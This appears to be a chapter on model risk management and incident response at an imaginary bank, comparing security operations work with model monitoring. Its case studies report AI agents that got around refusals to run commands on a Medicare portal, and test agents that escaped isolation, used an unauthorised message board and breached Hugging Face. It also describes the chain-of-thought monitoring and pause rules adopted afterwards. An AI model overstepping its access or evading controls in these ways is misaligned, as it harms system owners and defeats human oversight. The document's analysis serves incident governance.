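American bank supervisors have divided such roles since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued a letter known as SR 11-7. Besides the testing of models, the letter covered oversight by the board and senior management, policies, controls and "an appropriate incentive and organizational structure" (copy published by the FDIC, 2024). It separated ownership, control and compliance. Business units owned their models and answered for how they used them. Risk-control staff could restrict a model's use or temporarily excuse it from the usual validation, subject to deadlines and limits on its use. Internal auditors checked that the arrangement worked.

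On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter with the revised guidance. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a statement on models for detecting money laundering, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a booklet for bank examiners.

The new text keeps the older idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model. The Federal Reserve and its partners say the people doing this need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A validator without expertise may miss a fault, one who reports to the model's developer may keep quiet about it, and one without standing may be ignored by the head of product. The guidance also asks banks to define responsibilities clearly where incentives conflict, as they may between a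 model's developers and its validators.

Oversight should grow with a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and the size of the decisions based on it. The bank's loan model would therefore need more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for office paper. Under the guidance, adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted" if a model's errors persist beyond the bank's own performance limits. The guidance leaves that choice to the bank's policy and doesn't name an officer who may decide to do neither.

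The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on organisational structure. That is reasonable for a small bank with two modelling experts, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to let a model's owner influence the review. The guidance isn't enforceable, but supervisors can act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. Consistent with the guidance, the imaginary bank would have the model owner propose the acceptance, a validator challenge it, the head of risk sign it, and an auditor later check whether anyone reviewed it.

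### How repeated faults come to seem normal

Even a well-chosen decider can gradually come to accept more serious faults. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They investigated, concluded that the ring had enough material to spare and that a second ring stood behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

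On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because of the cold. Managers pressed them for proof, Thiokol reversed its advice, and seven people died the next day. Vaughan calls the long process before that evening the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the participants mostly followed the rules, documented their reasoning and believed the shuttle was safe. Each time, they accepted a slightly larger deviation than before, so nobody had to approve the total change at once.

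Other accounts place more weight on that final meeting and the pressure to launch. Both explanations can be true, because people who have approved a similar fault many times give in to pressure more easily. Hindsight is a more serious problem, because organisations accept thousands of anomalies that never hurt anyone, and a history of a disaster selects the one that did. Vaughan's work is strong evidence of how such a process can happen among careful people, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular accepted fault is to cause harm.

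The same process can happen in a machine learning team. If the bank reviews its error rate each quarter and accepts any rise of up to 10% over the previous quarter, eight consecutive rises of 10% would take the rate from 2% to 2 × 1.1⁸, or about 4.3%. Mistakes would more than double, from 20,000 to 43,000 a day, and no quarterly review would find a breach. If the limit were instead fixed at 10% above the original 2%, the second rise would breach it. The bank can also count how often it has renewed each acceptance, and give the third renewal to someone who did not sign the others.

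### What a written acceptance should contain

Suppose the bank finds that its model sends 200 Polish messages a day to the wrong queue. Each mistake costs 5 euros, for a total of about 1,000 euros a day. A special repair would cost 60,000 euros, but engineers can include it almost free in the next version, due in 30 days. Waiting until then would cost about 30,000 euros, so accepting the incident looks sensible. If the new version is two months late, however, waiting will cost about 90,000 euros, and the bank would have saved money by paying for the special repair.

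| Entry | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Fault and evidence | 200 misplaced Polish messages a day, estimated from a random sample in the log |
| Who bears the harm | Polish-speaking customers, who wait two extra days; about one of them a day is reporting a theft |
| Reason for waiting | A separate repair costs 60,000 euros; the next version is due in 30 days |
| Protection until then | A Polish-speaking clerk reads every Polish message in the replacement-cards queue each hour |
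| People | The model owner proposed it, card services objected, the head of risk decided |
| Early end | Any theft loss, or more than 300 misplaced messages in a day |
| Expiry | 30 days from signature; after that, clerks sort all Polish messages by hand |
| Renewals | None so far |

The record should include the objection so that a later reader can see whether the decider heard it. The expiry entry has to state what will happen if nobody acts. Otherwise, the fault will continue past the expiry date, and the bank will have accepted it indefinitely without anyone signing for it. The Federal Reserve and its partners make the more modest point that good records help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions when staff change.

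Recording an acceptance doesn't always make it valid. For example, no manager at a bank has the authority to accept a fault that breaks discrimination law, however much the repair costs.

### The account OpenAI did not report to police

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's automated review flagged the account. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account.

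The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI disclosed its earlier decision ten days later. The company's test for a referral is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI also said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause when making such decisions.

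Nobody disputes that the conversations took place. The disagreement is about how serious they were and who had the authority to decide that. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled such advice, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this, and no court has yet decided whether it is true. If it is, a department whose work includes the company's reputation overruled the employees who had reviewed the evidence, which is the conflict of interest that an independent safety function exists to prevent.

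OpenAI's concern about needless referrals is partly justified, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 violent accounts a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Referring every account would send the police to 9,995 people who would not attack anyone. If careful reading narrows the list to 200 accounts, including four of the five, each has a 2% chance of belonging to an attacker. That is too low to call an attack likely, but many people would accept 49 unnecessary visits for one chance to prevent a killing.

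The word "imminent" in OpenAI's test is harder to defend. It excludes an attack that is eight months away unless somebody has already found signs of a plan, even though such an attack leaves the police the most time to act. The word does make sense when police are deciding whether to break into a house tonight.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report of the conversations might have told them something important, or it might have added little to what they already knew. The outcome also makes the decision look worse than it may have looked in June 2025, when the reviewers could not know which flagged accounts would matter. Even so, OpenAI later wrote to the Canadian government that it would refer the same account if it discovered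 it today, so its view of what it could accept had changed.

The dispute has since moved to the courts and other authorities. In September 2026, 30 more lawsuits followed the end of a mediation that British Columbia's premier said OpenAI "walked away" from (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI in California later that month. Its attorney general said that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In February, the province's privacy commissioner had asked about OpenAI's policies and the shooter's interactions. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI is contesting that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge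 shooting*, 2026).

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. They argue that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that they had no duty to warn the police. California law requires licensed psychotherapists to protect third parties, but they say neither they nor ChatGPT is one. They also say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 17 December the judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records. If the chat history stays sealed, outsiders will be unable to check OpenAI's estimate of the danger against what its reviewers read.

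### The agent that entered a Medicare portal

During an internal test on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

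OpenAI found the episode almost two months later, while reviewing billions of old agent runs for misbehaviour. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after that record, by emailing an address where the public can report security weaknesses.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation combined two separate questions, whether the event had happened and whether the portal's owner needed to know. By 12 August the company knew enough to suspect that strangers could run commands on a government server. While OpenAI checked its facts, anyone else could have used the same weakness, and only the Australians could fix it.

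Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and said it is better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

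Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, responded faster but also had trouble judging the incident. Staff found the email during a daily inbox check, 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated the low rating and stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

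"Low" was a defensible estimate of the harm, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the information it took consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But the rating did not reflect how the agent had behaved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent met repeated refusals and found a way around them. An agent that does this on a statistics portal might do it on a system with patient records.

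Albanese judged severity and acceptability separately. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he called the situation "obviously unacceptable" in September. In November he described the effect on personal privacy as minor. The two judgments are compatible, just as a homeowner may find a break-in unacceptable even if the burglar takes nothing and the loss is small.

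The breach has so far led to new policy but no prosecution. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, whose findings it did not publish. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a blog that tracks AI incidents, lists several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Others are that it explore protections for companies that report promptly, including reports of near misses, and consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government also plans a new regulator and expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

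*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the agent broke no current law and that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is weak evidence that no offence took place.

### Where the law removes the choice

Companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. Reuters journalist Raphael Satter reports that OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The European Union, California and New York have each limited this choice, but only for events that fit their definitions.

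Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to report them to the Commission's AI Office.

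California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models, uses a narrower category, the critical safety incident. It covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its fitted parameters), and loss of control over a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach closely but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

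| Law | Deadline for a report | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Reaches credit models with the high-risk rules in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
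| RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents under Article 55 as 15 days, and two days for the gravest. Those deadlines come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act, as Article 55 itself sets no number of days. A company that hasn't signed the code therefore has more room to argue about what counts as "undue" delay.

The Medicare breach probably fits none of these definitions, because it killed and injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and exposed no known personal data. If it had been covered, a deadline counted from 12 August would have passed on 15 August under a 72-hour rule and on 27 August under a 15-day rule. OpenAI wrote on 10 September. A shorter deadline makes no difference if the law doesn't cover the event, so Australia's interest in near misses matters more than the number of days it chooses.

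The decision about the Tumbler Ridge account would probably also have fallen outside these duties. In June 2025 nobody had yet been harmed, and SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only once something counts as a critical safety incident. Even after the shooting, European law would still require someone to establish that an AI system led to it, at least indirectly. The American laws cover incidents involving a model's weights, loss of control or a catastrophe, and a user who writes about violence does not fit easily into any of these categories.

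Companies sometimes report incidents when it is unclear whether the law requires them to. In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki. According to Fortune, EU law may have required the report, but no US legislation did. The Commission's confirmation doesn't settle whether EU law required it, and the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

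Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify withholding the report. It also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the bank discovers in 2028 that its loan model unlawfully refuses women returning from maternity leave, the head of risk will be able to argue about how best to correct the model, but she will have no authority to leave the fault in place until the next version is ready or to keep it from the regulator.

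## How a security operations centre does similar work

The bank also has a security operations centre (SOC), which watches its computers, networks and staff accounts for attacks. Like the model team, the SOC has to find a few real problems among thousands of alerts and decide who should act on them. NIST's guide to this work is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

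### One suspicious login

At 3:12 on a Sunday morning, somebody signs in as one of the bank's mortgage advisers from a country where the adviser has never worked. The sign-in server records the time, account, IP address and device, and sends a copy to a central log store. An intruder who took over the server could delete the original record but not the copy.

Nelson and colleagues call any observable occurrence on a computer system an event. The bank logs hundreds of millions of events a day, so nobody reads them one by one. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers records from many systems and applies correlation rules, which look for combinations of events that are more suspicious than any one of them alone. One rule raises an alert when an account has five wrong password attempts, a login from a new country and a newly registered phone for sign-in codes, all within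 half an hour. On an ordinary day, 400 accounts have five wrong password attempts, 150 have a login from a new country and 60 have a newly registered phone, but only about two have all three.

The alert reaches a first-line analyst at 3:20. She checks the adviser's leave calendar and calls him on the number in his staff file, because the newly registered phone may belong to the intruder. He is at home and has not signed in. She locks the account at 3:41.

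The analyst then declares an incident. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in US law, which covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks the law or security policy. A stranger logged in to an adviser's account meets this definition. She rates it as high severity because advisers can open customers' loan applications, and passes it to an investigator.

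The investigator searches the past month's logs for the intruder's device and finds that it signed in to a second adviser's account at 10:40 p.m. on Thursday and copied 140 loan applications. No rule had raised an alert, because the intruder already had that adviser's password and connected from an address in the same city. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

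An incident lead now takes charge, keeps track of who is doing what, and asks the legal department whether the bank must notify the 140 customers. He could leave the second account open for a few hours to watch the intruder, which might reveal other stolen passwords, but the intruder might also copy more files. Nelson and colleagues warn that such a delay can be dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. The lead has the account locked at 5:10.

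At a closing review on Wednesday, the staff involved ask why nobody noticed the copying the previous Thursday. They add a rule for any unfamiliar device that opens more than 50 loan applications in an hour. The investigator had already put the intruder's device on a watch list on Sunday, which follows the guide's advice to share lessons as soon as they emerge.

Time to detect runs from the start of an attack to its discovery, and time to contain runs from discovery until the attack can no longer spread. In this case, the time to detect was 52 hours 40 minutes and the time to contain was 1 hour 50 minutes. If the investigator had looked only at the first account, the bank would have recorded 8 minutes to detect and 21 minutes to contain, so a careless investigation can make these figures look better.

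### Playbooks, severity and shifts

The analyst could lock an account at 3:41 without waking a manager because her playbook allowed it. A playbook lists the steps to take in a particular situation. Nelson and colleagues accept that no organisation can write one for every case, and suggest covering the most common incidents and the procedures that staff may need urgently. They also want the incident response policy to specify who may disconnect or shut down a system.

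The guide advises handling incidents in order of severity rather than first come, first served, because there are never enough people. It suggests weighing the importance of the system, the effect on services and data, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. The bank might turn these factors into four severity levels.

| Level | Example | Response | Who hears about it |
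|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An intruder controls the payments system | At once, with every available specialist | Chief executive |
| High | An intruder has opened customers' loan applications | Within 15 minutes, at any hour | Head of security |
| Medium | Malware on one laptop, already isolated | The same day | SOC manager |
| Low | An employee has installed unapproved software | Within a week | The employee's manager |

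Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalating an incident, which means adding resources or time, from elevating it, which means involving more senior managers. The investigator's discovery of the 140 applications might call for both.

Attacks can come at any hour, so many SOCs work in shifts. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays, training and illness, the bank needs about five people per seat. Serious incidents also outlast a shift. According to the guide, recovery usually took a day or two when NIST issued the previous edition in 2012, but now often takes weeks or months. Each incident therefore needs a running summary of the state of every task and the next steps, so that the morning shift doesn't repeat the night shift's work.

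Nelson and colleagues list performance measures among the usual contents of an incident response policy. Averages can be poor measures. If the SOC detects 99 incidents in ten minutes each and one after 60 days, the mean time to detect is about 14.6 hours, which is far from the actual time for any of them. The median is ten minutes, which gives no sign of the 60-day incident. The bank should therefore also report the longest detection time.

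### Searches of old logs

A SOC reviews past records as well as live events like the login. The investigator found the larger theft by searching records that were already two days old, and SOCs also run such searches when no alert has prompted them. In threat hunting, an analyst guesses what an undetected intruder might be doing and looks for evidence. Nelson and colleagues list threat hunting among the ways to identify threats, and they recommend regular manual review of logs from technologies that automated tools cannot monitor well enough.

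Suppose a hunter suspects that someone is guessing passwords slowly. The intruder tries one common password on each of 2,000 accounts a day, from a different address each time. No account reaches five wrong passwords, so the correlation rule never applies. Only the daily total of wrong passwords changes, rising from about 9,000 to 11,000. No single failed login shows whether an employee mistyped or a stranger guessed, but the hunter can see the rise in a month of daily totals and then look for accounts that someone eventually logged into from an unfamiliar device.

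New information can also make old records worth searching. If another bank reports in September that thieves are using a certain internet address, the SOC can search its own logs for that address. It may find an intrusion from July if it keeps logs for 90 days, but not if it keeps them for only 30. OpenAI similarly found its agent's visit to the Medicare portal by reviewing old runs almost two months later.

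Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to look for incidents early because, although signs of an attack may become more obvious as it progresses, by then it may have affected far more systems. The bank's rule requiring three suspicious actions, for example, raises few false alarms but gives an intruder time to complete all three.

### What SOC staff told researchers

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Five of the SOCs were in the United Kingdom, one was in Bulgaria and one was in India. Five of the seven served outside customers. Of the practitioners surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised alerts when there was no security event, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and 18 thought that detection and early analysis needed a human in the loop.

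The study takes its title from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, they found two meanings. Some alarms were mistakes by the tool. Others were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly found what it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. For example, one tool reported every outdated version of Java, and many companies knowingly kept old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers, although they base this on interviews, not a count of alarms.

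These two kinds of alarm need different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a bad rule, but a rule that correctly reports old Java software needs an exception for the computers where the company has accepted it. Sometimes neither remedy is easy. One SOC got an alarm each time a customer sold a kind of folding table, because the product's name matched a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The SOC could not switch the rule off without missing real attacks. At the bank, the drift alert about customers who write "Hi" is a benign trigger.

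Analysts also wasted time because colleagues had not told them about changes. In one organisation, they investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. The network team, who sat next to them, didn't know about the tool either. The bank's model team would have the same trouble if a department moved home insurance without telling anyone.

Pressure from customers can increase the number of alarms. Analysts at outside providers told the researchers that they passed on doubtful cases because they feared being fined, or missing an attack and looking incompetent. A provider that passes on everything leaves its customer to do the triage. Some SOCs also judge staff by how many tickets they close, which gives analysts a reason to choose the easy cases.

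Studies disagree about how serious a problem false alarms are. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) also used interviews and, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The loose meaning of "false positive" may explain some of this difference, since an analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms will report fewer false ones. Neither study can settle how common the problem is. Alahmadi and colleagues reached their participants through senior security staff, who may have put forward people from better-run teams.

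Kokulu and colleagues also found disagreements between SOC managers and analysts that could make a SOC less effective if nobody addressed them. The bank's model team could face a similar disagreement if its manager sees only how quickly analysts close alerts. The manager may believe triage is going well, while the analysts know they are closing alerts they do not understand.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested that understanding in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a security problem, and why. The employees gave the correct verdict in 83% of cases but rarely a correct justification. The sample is small and comes from a single SOC, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. A correct verdict reached for the wrong reason is hard to write into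 a playbook, and the next analyst can't learn from it. A review of closed alerts should therefore check the reason as well as the verdict.

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or about 55 a minute. One category in the title is attack attempts, which are real hostile acts that may achieve nothing. A team that labels every alert either "true" or "false" would have to choose one label for failed attacks, and two teams that chose differently would report very different false-alarm rates.

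Alahmadi and colleagues retell the well-known case of the American retailer Target, from which thieves stole card data in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection tool found the thieves' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. More staff or a better detector would not necessarily have helped. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say SOCs commonly do this because they distrust tools that raise many false alarms and fear disrupting the business.

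### The two kinds of monitoring compared

The table sets the SOC's work beside the monitoring of the bank's models.

| | Security operations centre | Model monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What is logged | Logins, network connections, programs that run, changes to accounts | Inputs, outputs, model versions, human corrections and later outcomes |
| What a fault looks like | Usually a set of linked records, such as three actions by one account | Sometimes one bad output, often only a higher rate of mistakes across many cases |
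| Whether an adversary adapts | Usually; intruders change addresses and methods when blocked | Rarely for message sorting, often for fraud detection |
| When the truth is known | Often within hours of a phone call or search, but a hidden intrusion may stay unknown for months | After 30 days for a message, two years for a loan, never for most refused applicants |
| Who responds | Analysts, investigators and an incident lead | The model's engineers, specialists such as fraud staff, and the model owner |
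| What repair means | Lock accounts, remove the intruder, close the weakness and restore clean systems | Restore an earlier version, change a threshold or retrain, and correct the affected cases |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | Senior managers, under the organisation's security policy | At the imaginary bank, the head of risk after hearing the model owner |

Nelson and colleagues list four responses to a risk, which also apply to models. The bank can accept the risk, mitigate it by reducing the fault, transfer it by sharing some of the consequences with someone else, or avoid it by removing its cause. For the 200 misplaced Polish messages a day, hourly checks by a clerk are mitigation, and sorting them all by hand is avoidance. Transfer would only partly help, because an insurer could repay a customer's stolen money but she would still wait two extra days for an answer.

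### Which practices carry over

A SOC's division of responsibility also suits model incidents, with almost no changes. A model incident also needs one lead, a running record and a person on duty who may stop the system without asking permission. The bank could have handled its 60 misplaced theft reports more easily with a playbook listing who could return Sorter 14 to service and who could block cards.

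Correlating events is just as useful. A small rise in messages to the replacement-cards queue means little on its own, and so does a new model version, since the bank releases several a year. A rule that combined the two could have prompted the analyst to search the log on Monday. To write such a rule, the bank would have to send records of software releases, app updates and changes to departments to the same place as its prediction logs. An automatically updated list of the software in use, which Nelson and colleagues recommend, would help too.

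Threat hunting has a direct equivalent too. Someone on the model team could spend an afternoon a week, without waiting for an alert, looking for theft reports that avoid the word "stolen", or for customers who wrote three times about the same problem. SOCs also use reports from outsiders to detect incidents. Nelson and colleagues advise monitoring these reports carefully, and complaints to the bank's telephone staff deserve the same attention.

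Opening a ticket for each suspicious case works less well for monitoring models. Suppose the sorting model's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, so that it makes 30,000 mistakes a day instead of 20,000. An analyst who opens one of the misrouted messages can confirm that it is in the wrong queue, but often can't tell whether it is one of the extra 10,000. The fault may be visible only in the error rate. If the SOC opened a ticket for each message, its analysts could correctly close all 30,000 as ordinary mistakes and never notice that the rate had risen. The ticket should instead give the error rate, the period when it rose and the groups of customers affected, with a sample of messages attached.

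The bank also can't contain a problem as narrowly as the SOC can. The SOC can isolate one infected laptop while thousands of others keep working, but the bank doesn't know which messages are the extra 10,000 mistakes. It has to change how it treats all messages, or a group in which mistakes are common, and most of the messages it holds back will be correctly sorted.

Confirming the repair also takes longer. The analyst knew within seconds that the adviser's account was locked. After engineers restore an earlier sorting model, the bank must check about 2,600 messages before a measured error rate of 2% is three standard errors below 3%. At 1,000 a day, that takes three days. Confirming a repair to the loan model may take two years, so the incident record needs a date for checking the outcomes.

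These differences between security and model monitoring have exceptions. The slow password guessing was a security fault visible only as a rate, and the agent that blocked the wrong card made a model error visible in one record. Adversaries also attack models. A thief who learns which messages lead to a blocked card can word his own accordingly. Where that is a risk, the bank should keep the details of its checks secret, as a SOC would. For an ordinary sorting fault, secrecy mostly prevents colleagues from helping.

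### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was both a security breach and a model fault. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

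| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff trace the activity to agents and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident the next day |
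| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and, on 16 July, announces it without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and staff begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, notifies Hugging Face and makes its involvement public |

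OpenAI staff saw the agents' behaviour first, but Hugging Face was first to notice the breach, between two and five days after 11 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after 11 July, which was 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was the source when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

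Most of OpenAI's delay came after detection. The 27 June alert was real and came two weeks before the breach, and on-call staff identified the agents as the cause. The mistake was letting the evaluation continue. OpenAI adds that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen it in May. Someone who knew about both the alert and the May observation might have made a different decision.

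The repair of 8 July also shows why a security fix may not end a model fault. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to greater access and rebuilt the service, which would have been a sensible response to an outside intruder. But the company then restarted evaluations with agents that behaved as before, and the agents found another way out.

Before the breach, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but not on these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, and for all tool use by its more powerful Astra-class models. Alerts now page both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish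 within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule reverses the decision of 27 June, because doubt now leads to a pause. A pause suits an evaluation because researchers can restart it later, though with some loss.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company used its own investigation to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same event does not show how well they would detect the next one. An earlier page would also have helped only if people had acted on it, and on 27 June they did not act on a page.

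### AI agents that triage security alerts

Hugging Face says that language models helped it detect the breach. The models sort its security records to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise, and correlating several such signs exposed the intrusion. By contrast, only two participants in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues reported using any tool based on machine learning.

Hugging Face also used models after the discovery. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions, put them in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models from outside providers, but their guardrails blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders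 to have such a model ready, although it distributes open models and so has an interest in giving that advice.

This is one company's account of its own success, and it omits how many real alerts the models dismissed, how many false ones they passed on, and whether analysts would have found the intrusion without them. A model's reconstruction of a known attack is easier to check than its triage decisions, because investigators can compare the reconstructed timeline with the log, whereas a mistaken dismissal may leave no trace.

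Comparing an AI agent with human analysts may not be a fair test. If analysts are right 83% of the time, as in the study by Moosmann and colleagues, a perfect agent would agree with them in only 83% of cases, while an agent that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Staged attacks, like seeded test cases, have known answers that the bank could compare with the agent's. The bank should also check the agent's reasons, which may be as unreliable as the analysts' were.

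### Three ways to divide the work

The bank could send all its model alerts to the SOC, which already has night shifts, paging and incident records. The number of alerts need not be a problem, since even 300 daily metrics with limits at three standard errors would add only one false alarm every two or three days. Interpreting the alerts is harder. A security analyst at 3 a.m. can follow a playbook for restoring the old app when 1% of messages are blank, but she has little basis for judging whether a 2.6% error rate in the mortgage queue comes from a fault or a change in interest rates. If nobody has broken in or violated a policy, the alert also doesn't meet the security definition of an incident, so she may correctly close it under the SOC's rules.

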